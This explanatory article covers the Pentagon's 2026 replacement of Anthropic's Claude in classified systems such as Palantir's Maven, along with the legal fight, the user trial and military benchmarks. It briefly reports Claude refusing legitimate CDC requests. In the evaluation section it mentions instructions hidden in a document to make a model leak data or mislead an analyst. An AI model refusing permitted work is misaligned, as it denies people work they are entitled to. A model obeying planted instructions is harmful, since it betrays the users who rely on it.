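# The Pentagon's Replacement of Claude with Models from OpenAI, Google and Others in 2026

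## Claude in military systems and the break with Anthropic

Claude is a family of artificial intelligence models from Anthropic, an American company. The US Department of Defense began using it in 2024, and at the start of 2026 it was the only model of its kind on the department's classified computer systems. During 2026 the department took Claude out of those systems and turned to models from OpenAI, Google and other suppliers. (Since September 2025 the department has also called itself the Department of War, and that name appears in court papers and official statements from the period.)

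The break grew out of a contract dispute. Anthropic let the military use Claude for most purposes but banned its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and engage targets without further human action. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use. When Anthropic refused, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that someone could use a supplier's product to sabotage or manipulate government systems. Anthropic sued. By early October 2026, a federal court in California had ruled for the company, an appeals court in Washington had ruled for the government, and the Pentagon had stopped using Claude.

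### Language models and classified networks

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to text. Its developer trains it on enormous quantities of writing, and it can then summarise a report, translate a message, answer a question or write computer code. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided the California half of the dispute, describes LLMs as systems that find "patterns and associations in language" in massive datasets. With access to other software, a model such as Claude can also work as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.

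The court also noted, and neither side disputed, that an LLM can give answers its developers did not intend or repeat errors in its training data, and that the danger grows when the model acts with little supervision. Anthropic relied partly on this point in arguing to keep its two limits.

The US government keeps classified information on closed networks, separate from the public internet and from the unclassified networks used for most office work. Unclassified networks can still hold sensitive material, such as "controlled unclassified information", which the government restricts but does not classify. The Pentagon assigns cloud services an "impact level" based on the data they may hold. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information. Level 6 covers data classified up to "Secret", which is below "Top Secret", as the technology news site The Decoder explained when Claude first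 reached that level.

Staff can reach a commercial chatbot on an unclassified machine with relatively little preparation. A classified network is closed, so someone has to install a copy of the model inside it, and cloud providers and the department test each new version before approving it for operations. A company can therefore hold a large Pentagon contract and still have no model on classified networks.

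### Palantir and the Maven Smart System

Claude came into classified systems through Palantir, a data-integration and analytics company whose software the military already used. Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, which US commands use to combine intelligence data and plan operations, including strikes. The fullest public description of Maven is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The explainer drew on public demonstrations, press reports and unpublished Palantir documents.

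The platform came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to bring AI to military users. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place shortly afterwards. The name "Maven" still covers a wider set of projects, including software that recognises targets in images. The Maven Smart System is the interface that shows users the results.

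The platform handles a targeting task roughly as follows. It gathers drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map; US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around each possible target, and human analysts check the labels. A user then picks a target, and the software proposes aircraft or other means of striking it, comparing them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work had previously required eight or nine separate systems.

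According to an assessment cited by CSIS, about 20 soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS's estimate of about 80,000 Maven users is less certain, because it extrapolates from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 using Palantir's own claim that the number doubles every six months.

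Claude supplied Maven's language functions but did not draw the yellow boxes. These functions reach Maven through another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). Users can ask questions in ordinary English, analyse uploaded documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and request possible courses of action. The public accounts of Claude in Maven describe decision support, in which software informs or proposes a military decision that a person then makes. It is hard to say how much Claude added. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told the journalist Katrina Manson that LLMs made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but CSIS repeats the figure without explaining how the agency measured it.

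The Pentagon set about removing Claude, the language model inside Maven, just as it was making the platform permanent and planning to expand its use. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that a memorandum signed by Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg on 9 March 2026 called for Maven to become a formal programme with its own budget line by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September.

### How Claude entered government work

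US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. That November, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that the Claude 3 and 3.5 models were available in Palantir's AIP on servers with Impact Level 6 approval. The companies proposed using the models to process large volumes of data, spot patterns, review documents, and help officials decide faster when time was short. Palantir called itself the first industry partner to bring Claude into classified environments.

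From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, versions of Claude built for national security customers, which Anthropic did not announce publicly until June. According to Anthropic, these models refuse less often when a user works with classified material, and they handle defence documents, cybersecurity data and certain languages better than the ordinary versions. Anthropic gave no test results with the announcement. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cited a person familiar with the product who said the models could run in Top Secret environments.

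In 2025 the commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, which shows why a separate version was useful. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem. Government lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly against the company, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record to suggest that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the solution.

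By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy, which lists prohibited uses of its models, was looser for Pentagon work than for commercial customers. The Pentagon policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but these bans were contractual promises that no technical safeguard enforced.

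The government kept widening Anthropic's access while those bans were in place. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets defence contractors, granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. In June 2025 Claude received approval for the most sensitive grades of unclassified cloud work. That August, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. The California court drew on this history when it judged the supply-chain finding, and noted that the Pentagon had identified no such risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026. Much of the detail comes from declarations by Anthropic's staff, though the government did not contest it.

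### The July 2025 agreements and GenAI.mil

The Pentagon always had AI suppliers other than Anthropic. On 14 July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The ceiling is the most the department may spend under each agreement, not the amount each company earned.

The stated purpose was to build "agentic AI workflows", chains of tasks that a model carries out with some independence. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the department did not name the missions, though it had earlier mentioned intelligence analysis, logistics and campaign planning. Anthropic's award was a two-year prototype "other transaction agreement", a flexible contract outside the usual procurement rules. Anthropic said it would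 develop prototypes with the department, tune them on defence data, and help officials foresee how adversaries might use AI.

Five months later, the Pentagon made commercial AI much more widely available for unclassified work. On 9 December 2025 the War Department (2025) launched GenAI.mil, a portal that offers commercial AI models to its civilian staff, contractors and military personnel. The portal is approved for Impact Level 5, which allows controlled unclassified information but not classified information. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the department later added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

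The dispute with Anthropic began in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told the company that it would have to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two limits. Work on an unclassified portal hardly touches either limit. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* cites a person with knowledge of the talks who said that people would be using such tools for PowerPoint slides, not for autonomous weapons. The clause mattered far more for classified work, where Claude was already in use.

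### Why Claude was alone on classified systems

According to Axios, Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems in mid-February 2026. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available in unclassified systems, where their makers had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the Pentagon. The July agreements had given all four companies the same contract ceiling, but only Anthropic had completed the separate step of getting onto classified networks.

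The Pentagon's dependence on Claude was partly a matter of timing. Anthropic had gone in first, in 2024, through Palantir, a contractor whose servers were already approved for classified work. Palantir says its software works with many models, and commercial customers of its AIP platform can choose among them. On a classified network, users can choose only from models that the government has cleared and someone has installed. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later said that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that he could not simply switch on a few other models. Michael was defending the pace of the changeover, so the remark served the department's interests, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

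Contract terms held the others back too. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that classified work would need "a new or modified agreement", and talks with all three companies continued that month. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that xAI became the second company to win approval for classified settings in the last week of February. But approval did not put Grok into every tool that relied on Claude. In March, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, still described his company's products as integrated with Anthropic and said other models would probably follow.

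The Pentagon depended on Anthropic as its only supplier. According to press reports, the military used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and later in the war in Iran. After the Maduro raid, the Pentagon claimed that an Anthropic executive had raised concerns about the use of the model, which Anthropic denied. A senior official conceded to Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. Officials took this dependence as a reason to insist on unrestricted terms, since they did not want to argue with a company over individual uses. It also meant they could not stop using Claude immediately, and even the order to remove it gave the Pentagon several months to do so.

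### Chronology of the break

- 9 January 2026: Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.
- 24 February: Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause.
- 27 February: Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but allowed the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out.
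- 27 February, a little over an hour later: Hegseth announced on X that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
- 3 March: Hegseth made the designation under two laws, the defence procurement provision 10 U.S.C. § 3252 ("Section 3252") and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.
- 9 March: Anthropic sued in the federal court for the Northern District of California, while a separate case over the 2018 act went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.
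- 26 March: The California court issued a preliminary injunction against Trump's order and Hegseth's measures, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers.
- 8 April: The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, in an order that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).
- 1 May: The Pentagon announced agreements with AI companies for its classified networks, where CSIS counts OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, by then the owner of xAI, among the new suppliers.
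- 19 May: The D.C. Circuit heard the case, and two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.
- Late May: Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon was trying out OpenAI and Google models with 25 "power users", its name for staff who already use its AI tools heavily.
- 27 August: The California court ruled that the government had acted unlawfully and set aside the designation under Section 3252.
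- 25 September: The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.
- 5 October: The BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, news that 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, relayed in South Korea.
- 21 October: Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials had asked the D.C. Circuit to take another look at its ruling.

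The six-month period began with Trump's order on 27 February, not in May, and ended on 27 August, coincidentally the day of the California ruling. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer separately gave the department's components 180 days, or until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. About half of the time had passed when the trial with 25 users became public. The department missed both deadlines, and on 11 September it was still preparing to move the last classified work off Claude by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

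## Removing Claude from classified systems

News reports used the word "phase-out" for several measures: cancelling the Pentagon's own contracts with Anthropic, deleting Claude from its systems, making contractors stop using Claude on defence work, and forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic at all. Trump and Hegseth did not distinguish between them in their posts of 27 February 2026, but not all of the measures took effect.

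| Measure | Who ordered it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling Anthropic's own contracts | Trump, who wrote that the government would not do business with the company again | Accounts conflict |
| Deleting Claude from department systems | Trump and Hegseth, then the department's chief information officer | Took about seven months; the department confirmed the end in October |
| Ending contractors' use of Claude on defence work | Hegseth and the chief information officer | Took effect, with uneven enforcement |
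| Barring contractors from any business with Anthropic | Hegseth | The California court blocked it on 26 March, and the government conceded that no statute allowed it |

Sources disagree about whether the Pentagon cancelled its own contracts with Anthropic. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* states that it did so after notifying the company of the designation on 4 March. In California, however, the government argued that Anthropic did not need an injunction, partly because it had not yet lost its federal contracts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California replied that this was because of the court's own temporary order. The government had a reason to play down the damage, but its account is probably safer to rely on because it knew the state of its contracts. Cancelling them would not have removed Claude from Maven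 in any case, because Palantir supplied it there.

Hegseth's bar on all dealings with Anthropic went much further than the Pentagon's own use of Claude. Read literally, it prohibited a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for payroll. Hegseth never withdrew the order, and at a March hearing government lawyers refused to agree to an injunction against it. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company in alarm about the government's measures.

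Agencies that only had to block access to Claude removed it quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on 27 February, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon had Claude inside working military software, and Trump and Hegseth gave it six months to remove the model. Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep supplying its services during that time, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful. Amodei had already offered several times to help the department move to another supplier, according to emails and testimony before the California court.

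### The 180-day memorandum

In early March, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, issued the instructions for carrying out the removal that the two posts had lacked. Her memorandum, titled "Removal of Anthropic, PBC Products in DoW Systems", gave senior leaders, the commanders of the combatant commands and the heads of defence agencies 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from every departmental system and network, and from the lists and marketplaces through which the department buys technology. Companies had the same deadline to stop using the products on defence contracts.

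CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, the first report of the memorandum, listed systems for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defence and cyber warfare among those covered. Their inclusion does not establish that Claude was running in nuclear or missile-defence systems. The main task a source described to CBS News was sifting large numbers of intelligence reports, summarising them and finding patterns faster than an analyst could.

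Davies could grant exemptions that let the Pentagon keep using Claude after the deadline, and only she could approve them. According to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026), she would consider them "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", for mission-critical work that directly supported national security operations and had no workable alternative. The unit asking for an exemption also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. It is not publicly known whether Davies approved any requests.

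The California court dates the memorandum to 5 March, while CBS News and Reuters date it to 6 March, so the 180 days were due to end on 1 or 2 September. On 2 April, Davies issued a second memorandum that restarted the count and moved the deadline to 29 September.

Few people outside the department knew of the second memorandum until July, when Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) revealed it. It was almost identical to the first, but Davies no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The Pentagon did not explain the change, but it probably made it because the California court had suspended Hegseth's designation under Section 3252 a week before the second memorandum. Without the risk finding, the memorandum looked more like an ordinary change of supplier, which the court still allowed.

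How late the Pentagon was also depends on which deadline is used. It missed the original target of 27 August, but Davies had replaced the early September deadline before that date arrived. From April onwards, the department's internal deadline was 29 September.

### The order reaches contractors

Commands and agencies had to issue their own orders to carry out the memorandum, and some were slow. The Air Force issued its order, less than a page long, on 21 May. On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to search their systems for Anthropic products, report what they found by 1 August and remove everything by 1 September. The laboratory set its deadline four weeks early to leave time for paperwork and contract changes.

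Large contractors passed the demand down to their suppliers. In April, the defence manufacturer General Atomics sent a letter, *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026), telling suppliers to review the memorandum and their orders, and to expect checks. The letter still described Anthropic's products as an unacceptable supply-chain risk, the phrase that Davies dropped that month.

A company may not know that it uses Claude. Software firms build on one another's products, so a contractor can buy a document-search tool without realising that it sends queries to Claude. Breaking Defense pointed out that even producing an accurate inventory, before removing any code, could be hard.

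By mid-July contractors were also receiving contradictory requests. *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), a guide for affected companies by the law firm Mayer Brown, described offices within the same agency sending different forms with different deadlines. Some forms had a single checkbox, in one case so badly worded that a company could arguably tick either answer. Others were long questionnaires about subcontractors and future plans, with a reminder that false statements to the government are a crime. Several prime contractors, the firms that deal directly with the Pentagon, had written their own forms, which did not match the government's requests.

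Mayer Brown advised companies to check each request against the relevant contract, because some went beyond what the contract required. Neither of Hegseth's two supply-chain designations stopped a contractor from using Claude for commercial work unrelated to defence. The firm also told clients to record any extra labour and delay, since these might support a claim for more money, which could leave the Pentagon paying some of the contractors' costs.

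Some companies began replacing Claude before receiving a form. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reported that, in the first week, an investor in defence start-ups told CNBC that ten of its companies had backed away from Claude for defence work and were replacing it. They read the rules strictly because they had large military contracts.

### Replacing a model inside Maven

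Replacing Claude in Maven was harder than replacing a chatbot on an office computer, because other parts of Maven's software relied on Claude's output. It involved four kinds of work, some of which could overlap.

The Pentagon needed another model on the classified cloud. Scientific American noted that OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, but its models were not yet running there. Before the break, an official conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said on 17 March that the department would need more than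 a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products it was using for operations in Iran. heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* reported that engineering work on several models had begun by then.

The new model then had to pass security tests. The California court described the procedure for Claude, relying on an Anthropic executive's declaration that the government did not rebut. Cloud providers and the department give a model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with baseline results and human answers. The developer does not run or supervise the tests.

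Approving a new model may not be enough, because the system around it also has a security certification. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated in Reuters' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026) that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Another contractor expected it to take months. Swapping the model inside Maven is a smaller change than replacing Maven, which may be why the move went faster than Saunders estimated.

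Palantir also had to rebuild parts of its software. Maven contained many prompts (written instructions for a model) and workflows (sequences of automated tasks). Palantir had built these with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. A Pentagon official involved in testing the replacements found that models responded differently to the same prompt, and that rewording it for each model improved the results.

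A small difference in output can break a workflow. Suppose a model extracts place names from a hundred intercepted messages and returns them as a plain list, which the next program puts on a map. If the new model adds a sentence of explanation above the list, the mapping program may fail to read it. Engineers have to find such faults by rerunning each workflow and checking the result, and in targeting software a misplaced location is a serious error.

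Finally, staff who had learned how to prompt Claude had to adjust their wording for the new model and learn which of its answers needed checking. An IT contractor told Reuters that the department's career technology staff hated the change because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI".

Parts of the military moved away from Claude at different speeds. Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that Colonel Arlon Smith, director of the Marine Corps' Project Dynamis, ruled out using Claude in Maven as early as 20 March. US forces fighting Iran could not drop it as quickly. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic*, a Bloomberg report from late May, described the military as still relying heavily on Claude in Maven for its classified operations in Iran.

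### Costs, delays and staff reactions

There is little public evidence on the cost of the change. Saunders called the cost substantial and said the department would also lose productivity, but gave no figure. Palantir's Maven-related contracts are potentially worth more than $1 billion, which indicates the size of the programme but not the cost of changing one component.

Interviews that Reuters published on 19 March give the clearest descriptions of lost work. One official said staff had gone back to Microsoft Excel for some searches of large datasets that Claude had handled. Programmers lost Claude Code, which several people said was widely used across the department. Developers also expected to lose the agents they had built to sift large amounts of data. A senior official acknowledged their frustration but said they should not have relied on one tool.

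A Pentagon technologist said some colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the six months ran out. Other staff complied, one official said, because "no one wants to end their career over this." Contractors had to choose between committing to a competitor and removing Claude in a way they could quickly reverse.

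These accounts show reluctance, but they are weak evidence of how the removal went. Reuters gathered them less than three weeks into it, mostly from anonymous sources, and several of those sources predicted problems that had not yet happened. By May, an official was saying that experienced users had resisted the new models less than the Pentagon expected. In September, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that the transition had "been great", though he was one of its leading advocates and therefore not neutral.

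The same week, a US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official was talking about GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal, rather than classified systems, and blamed the portal's inability to run agents or work inside an email inbox. Putting Claude on the portal would not by itself have added those features.

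### Whether the removal is complete

On 10 September, Michael gave the first public figure for progress, telling reporters that "about 90%" had moved off Claude. He said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) specified that the 90% referred to the department's classified AI workload.

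Michael's figure was an estimate, and he did not explain how he had arrived at it. Workload could be measured by the number of systems, users or queries, and each would give a different percentage. He also did not identify the remaining tenth, which might have been little-used tools that nobody had bothered to convert, or the systems that were hardest to change.

His statement about Maven is easier to check. Maven still depended on Claude in late May, so "months ago" in September suggests a move in June or July. That timing is plausible because engineers would have had a month or two after the classified-network agreements of 1 May to install a model and convert the workflows.

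On 5 October the BBC reported that the department had confirmed it had stopped using Anthropic's products. According to the Taiwanese article *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), several sources told the BBC that Claude was in use until early October, including in operations against Iran, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account. Within the military's main intelligence and data systems, Claude helped to organise satellite and drone imagery and identify possible targets.

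That sounds like Maven, and if it was, either Michael or the BBC's sources were wrong about when Maven moved. But both could be right if Claude also served other intelligence systems and those were part of the remaining tenth. Palantir may also have made another model the default in Maven while some users kept access to Claude. 吳's summary does not name the system in use in October, and the people who described it were anonymous. Michael spoke on the record but had a strong incentive to present the change as nearly done.

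The accounts mostly agree. Claude was still doing some classified work in September, and the department said in early October that this had ended. The announcement came 39 days after the original six months expired and six days after Davies's final deadline. 정 put the delay at around two months, which is too long if the count starts at the end of August. Any use of Claude after 29 September either had an exemption from Davies or broke her order.

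Even if the Pentagon stopped using Claude completely, the software its programmers had written with Claude Code would remain. Contractors have the same difficulty, and their trade associations complained to the California court that the government had given no clear guidance on products containing "Anthropic-assisted work product".

News reports in April, cited by the California court, indicated that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model offered for defensive cybersecurity. Davies had ordered Anthropic's products out of every departmental system weeks earlier. It is unclear whether the NSA had an exemption, or whether the department's October statement covered its use of Mythos.

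Anthropic's victory in California did not bring Claude back, because the court still allowed the Pentagon to stop buying from the company by lawful means. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case it had lost there. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed that case as open in mid-November.

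## The trial of replacement models by 25 users

While engineers prepared other models for Maven, the Pentagon had some of its own staff test the candidates. Almost everything public about this trial comes from one senior defence official, who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg for a late May 2026 article that The Star also carried. Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, had said on the record in March that it was "actively pursuing multiple LLMs", according to Bloomberg Government. His remark supports the general account that the Pentagon was considering other models, but none of the details of the trial.

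### What the official described

The tests began at the start of March, three days after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. If the three days are counted from his post on X, the tests began on 2 March, the day before the formal designation. The public did not hear of the trial until nearly three months later.

The 25 power users worked in five theatre commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in different parts of the world. The number of users from each command and their jobs are not public.

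The trial included models from OpenAI and Google, among others. There is no public list of the other models or of the versions tested, and it is unclear whether the users tried Claude under the same conditions. If they did not, the trial could rank the replacements against each other without showing whether any of them matched Claude.

The official did not name the digital platform the users worked on, but it was separate from Maven. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that staff could not use OpenAI's models on the ordinary version of GenAI.mil until 31 August, so the trial probably did not use that version. It is also unknown whether the users worked with classified data.

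The Star describes the Pentagon's question both as which models the users favoured most and as which were most effective at supporting military operations. The answers could differ, since users may like a model that is pleasant to use but makes more mistakes.

The official reported only one early finding about the models, that they worked best with differently worded prompts. Some users had expected to prefer Anthropic. Users resisted the alternatives less than the Pentagon had predicted, but this does not show that they preferred them. The official declined to give measurements or interim rankings and did not say how users rated any particular model.

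The Pentagon wanted to offer its operators several models so that no company had a favoured position, and the official thought different models might work better in different situations. The official also said the department might publish the final evaluation, but it does not appear to have done so by early December 2026.

### What a trial like this measures

Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise 40 intelligence reports about a port. (This example is invented.) Someone testing the model could examine several qualities, and a model might do well on one and badly on another:

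- User preference: whether the analyst would rather work with this model's summary than with another's.
- Task accuracy: whether the summary matches the reports, with nothing important wrong or missing.
- Reliability under pressure: whether the model stays accurate when reports are missing or contradictory, when time is short, or when the analyst repeats the request.
- Refusal rate: how often the model declines a legitimate request or avoids answering it.
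- Security: whether an outsider could make the model leak data or mislead the analyst, for example by hiding an instruction in one of the reports.

Asking 25 users which model they favour measures preference directly. They would also notice refusals and obvious errors. But someone has to check the answers against the source documents to measure accuracy, and specialists have to attack the system to measure security.

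Users' preferences are an especially poor guide to accuracy when a response leaves something out. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested models on military planning and found that about 60% of their failures to meet a requirement were omissions. In one case, the documents named seven partner governments, but Claude Opus 5 wrote only of "willing regional partners". The phrase reads well, so a user would have to know the documents to notice what it leaves out.

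Experts also disagree about what counts as a good answer. Four trained military planners graded the same 190 points in that study and split two against two on 26 of them. A ranking based on 25 users' opinions would contain some of the same disagreement, even if every user was careful.

### What 25 users and 300 prompts can show

The numbers in this part are invented, since the Pentagon has released none. If 16 of the 25 users preferred the same model, it would have 64% of the votes. But the Pentagon presumably wants to know about all its heavy users, and another 25 might vote differently. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the share of all heavy users who prefer the model, made up of the values that are reasonably compatible with the result.

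A quick calculation uses the standard error, √(0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 25), which is 0.096. About two standard errors either side of 64% gives a range of 45% to 83%. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small groups, gives about 45% to 80%.

Because the range includes 50%, the vote would not show that most heavy users preferred the model. If users were evenly divided between two models, about 23% of such trials would still produce a split of 16 to 9 or wider. The winner would need at least 18 votes to bring that chance below 5%.

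Results for individual commands would be even less certain. If a command supplied five users and four of them chose the same model, the interval would run from about 38% to 96%. The trial could therefore provide little evidence of which model suited which command. Letting users try hundreds of prompts each would make their opinions better informed but would not add users. Colleagues in the same command also tend to do similar work and may swap prompts, so their opinions are not fully independent.

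Detecting rare errors requires much larger tests. If a model made serious errors on 1% of prompts, a test of 300 prompts would still have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of finding none. A test with no serious errors would therefore not rule out an error rate of about 1%. At that rate, a model answering 10,000 requests a day would make about 100 serious errors daily.

If a model makes no errors in a test, dividing three by the number of prompts gives a rough upper limit on its error rate. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 prompts without an error. Those prompts would also have to resemble real work, because a model that answers 3,000 easy questions correctly may still fail on hard ones.

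### Experienced users and familiar prompts

Power users are a sensible group to ask because they know the work and can explain what is wrong with an answer. But they are not typical of the department's staff. They have learned to phrase requests well and spot poor replies, so a model may perform better for them than for a newcomer. They may also be more forgiving of AI than colleagues who tried it once and gave up.

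The users gained some of their experience by working with Claude. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* suggested that power users would be the most exposed to the change because they had built the most customised workflows. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told the magazine she worried about a slightly higher risk of automation bias, the tendency to leave too much to a machine. Users would keep checking for Claude's familiar mistakes while the new model made different ones. They might then report being happy with a replacement before learning where it failed.

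The trial began just after the department's leaders banned Claude, and the participants presumably knew which result their superiors wanted. Testers can reduce this pressure by hiding the models' names and showing the answers in random order. The official did not say whether the Pentagon did so.

A prompt that a user has spent months refining with Claude puts a new model at a disadvantage. Reusing it is still useful for finding out how well the model can take over existing work without changes. Testers who rewrite the prompt for each model learn instead what the model can do once staff have adapted to it. The official's remark about varying the prompts suggests that the participants did at least some rewriting.

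Rewriting prompts can also bias the comparison, since a model will look better if testers spend more time on its prompts than on a rival's. Testers should score the models on new questions, because a prompt adjusted until it works well on one question may do worse on others.

The Star reported that Under Secretary Emil Michael expected Anthropic's rivals to release models every month or two with "similar capabilities" to Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. The versions that users tried when the evaluation began in March might therefore be out of date by the time the Pentagon finished it.

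### Published tests of military planning and law

Researchers outside the Pentagon have published larger and more detailed tests, but they used the companies' public models. The Pentagon's versions have different safeguards, so the results are only a rough guide to what military users see.

The most recent is the October 2026 planning test by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, most of whom work for Scale AI, which sells AI services to the military. It covers mission analysis, the stage of planning in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with 10 to 12 documents that were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. Each model had to write a brief of up to 3,000 words. Another AI model checked the briefs against 1,257 requirements that the experts had written.

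The best of the 20 models, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. A second score gives important items more weight and subtracts points for harmful mistakes, with 1 for a perfect brief. Muse Spark scored 0.574, Grok 4.6 scored 0.540 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.514. The test covered only ten crises, so the margin of error was about 0.08 either way, which is too large to rank these three.

Models were better at repeating information than at working out what it implied. They met 58% of the requirements that a single document answered outright, but only 33% of those that called for a planning judgment not found in any document. Every model also averaged three to five harmful mistakes per brief, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the fewest, at 3.1, although it ranked fifth for coverage. A commander more worried about false statements than gaps might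 reasonably choose it over a model with a higher total.

The study has no scores for briefs written by people, because a planning team needs a week or more to write one and the researchers spent the experts' time on the requirements instead. The best model's score of 62% therefore does not show whether the model is better or worse than a military staff.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an academic test from early 2026, gave nine models 136 anonymised scenarios based on conflicts since 1945 and asked for tactical decisions. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.80 in urban scenarios, ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro at 0.74 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.71. All three did better in open country, where there were fewer civilians and protected buildings. When the models answered, Claude's recommendations complied with the laws of war in 92% of the instances where a legal limit applied, compared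 with 88.5% for GPT and 85% for Gemini.

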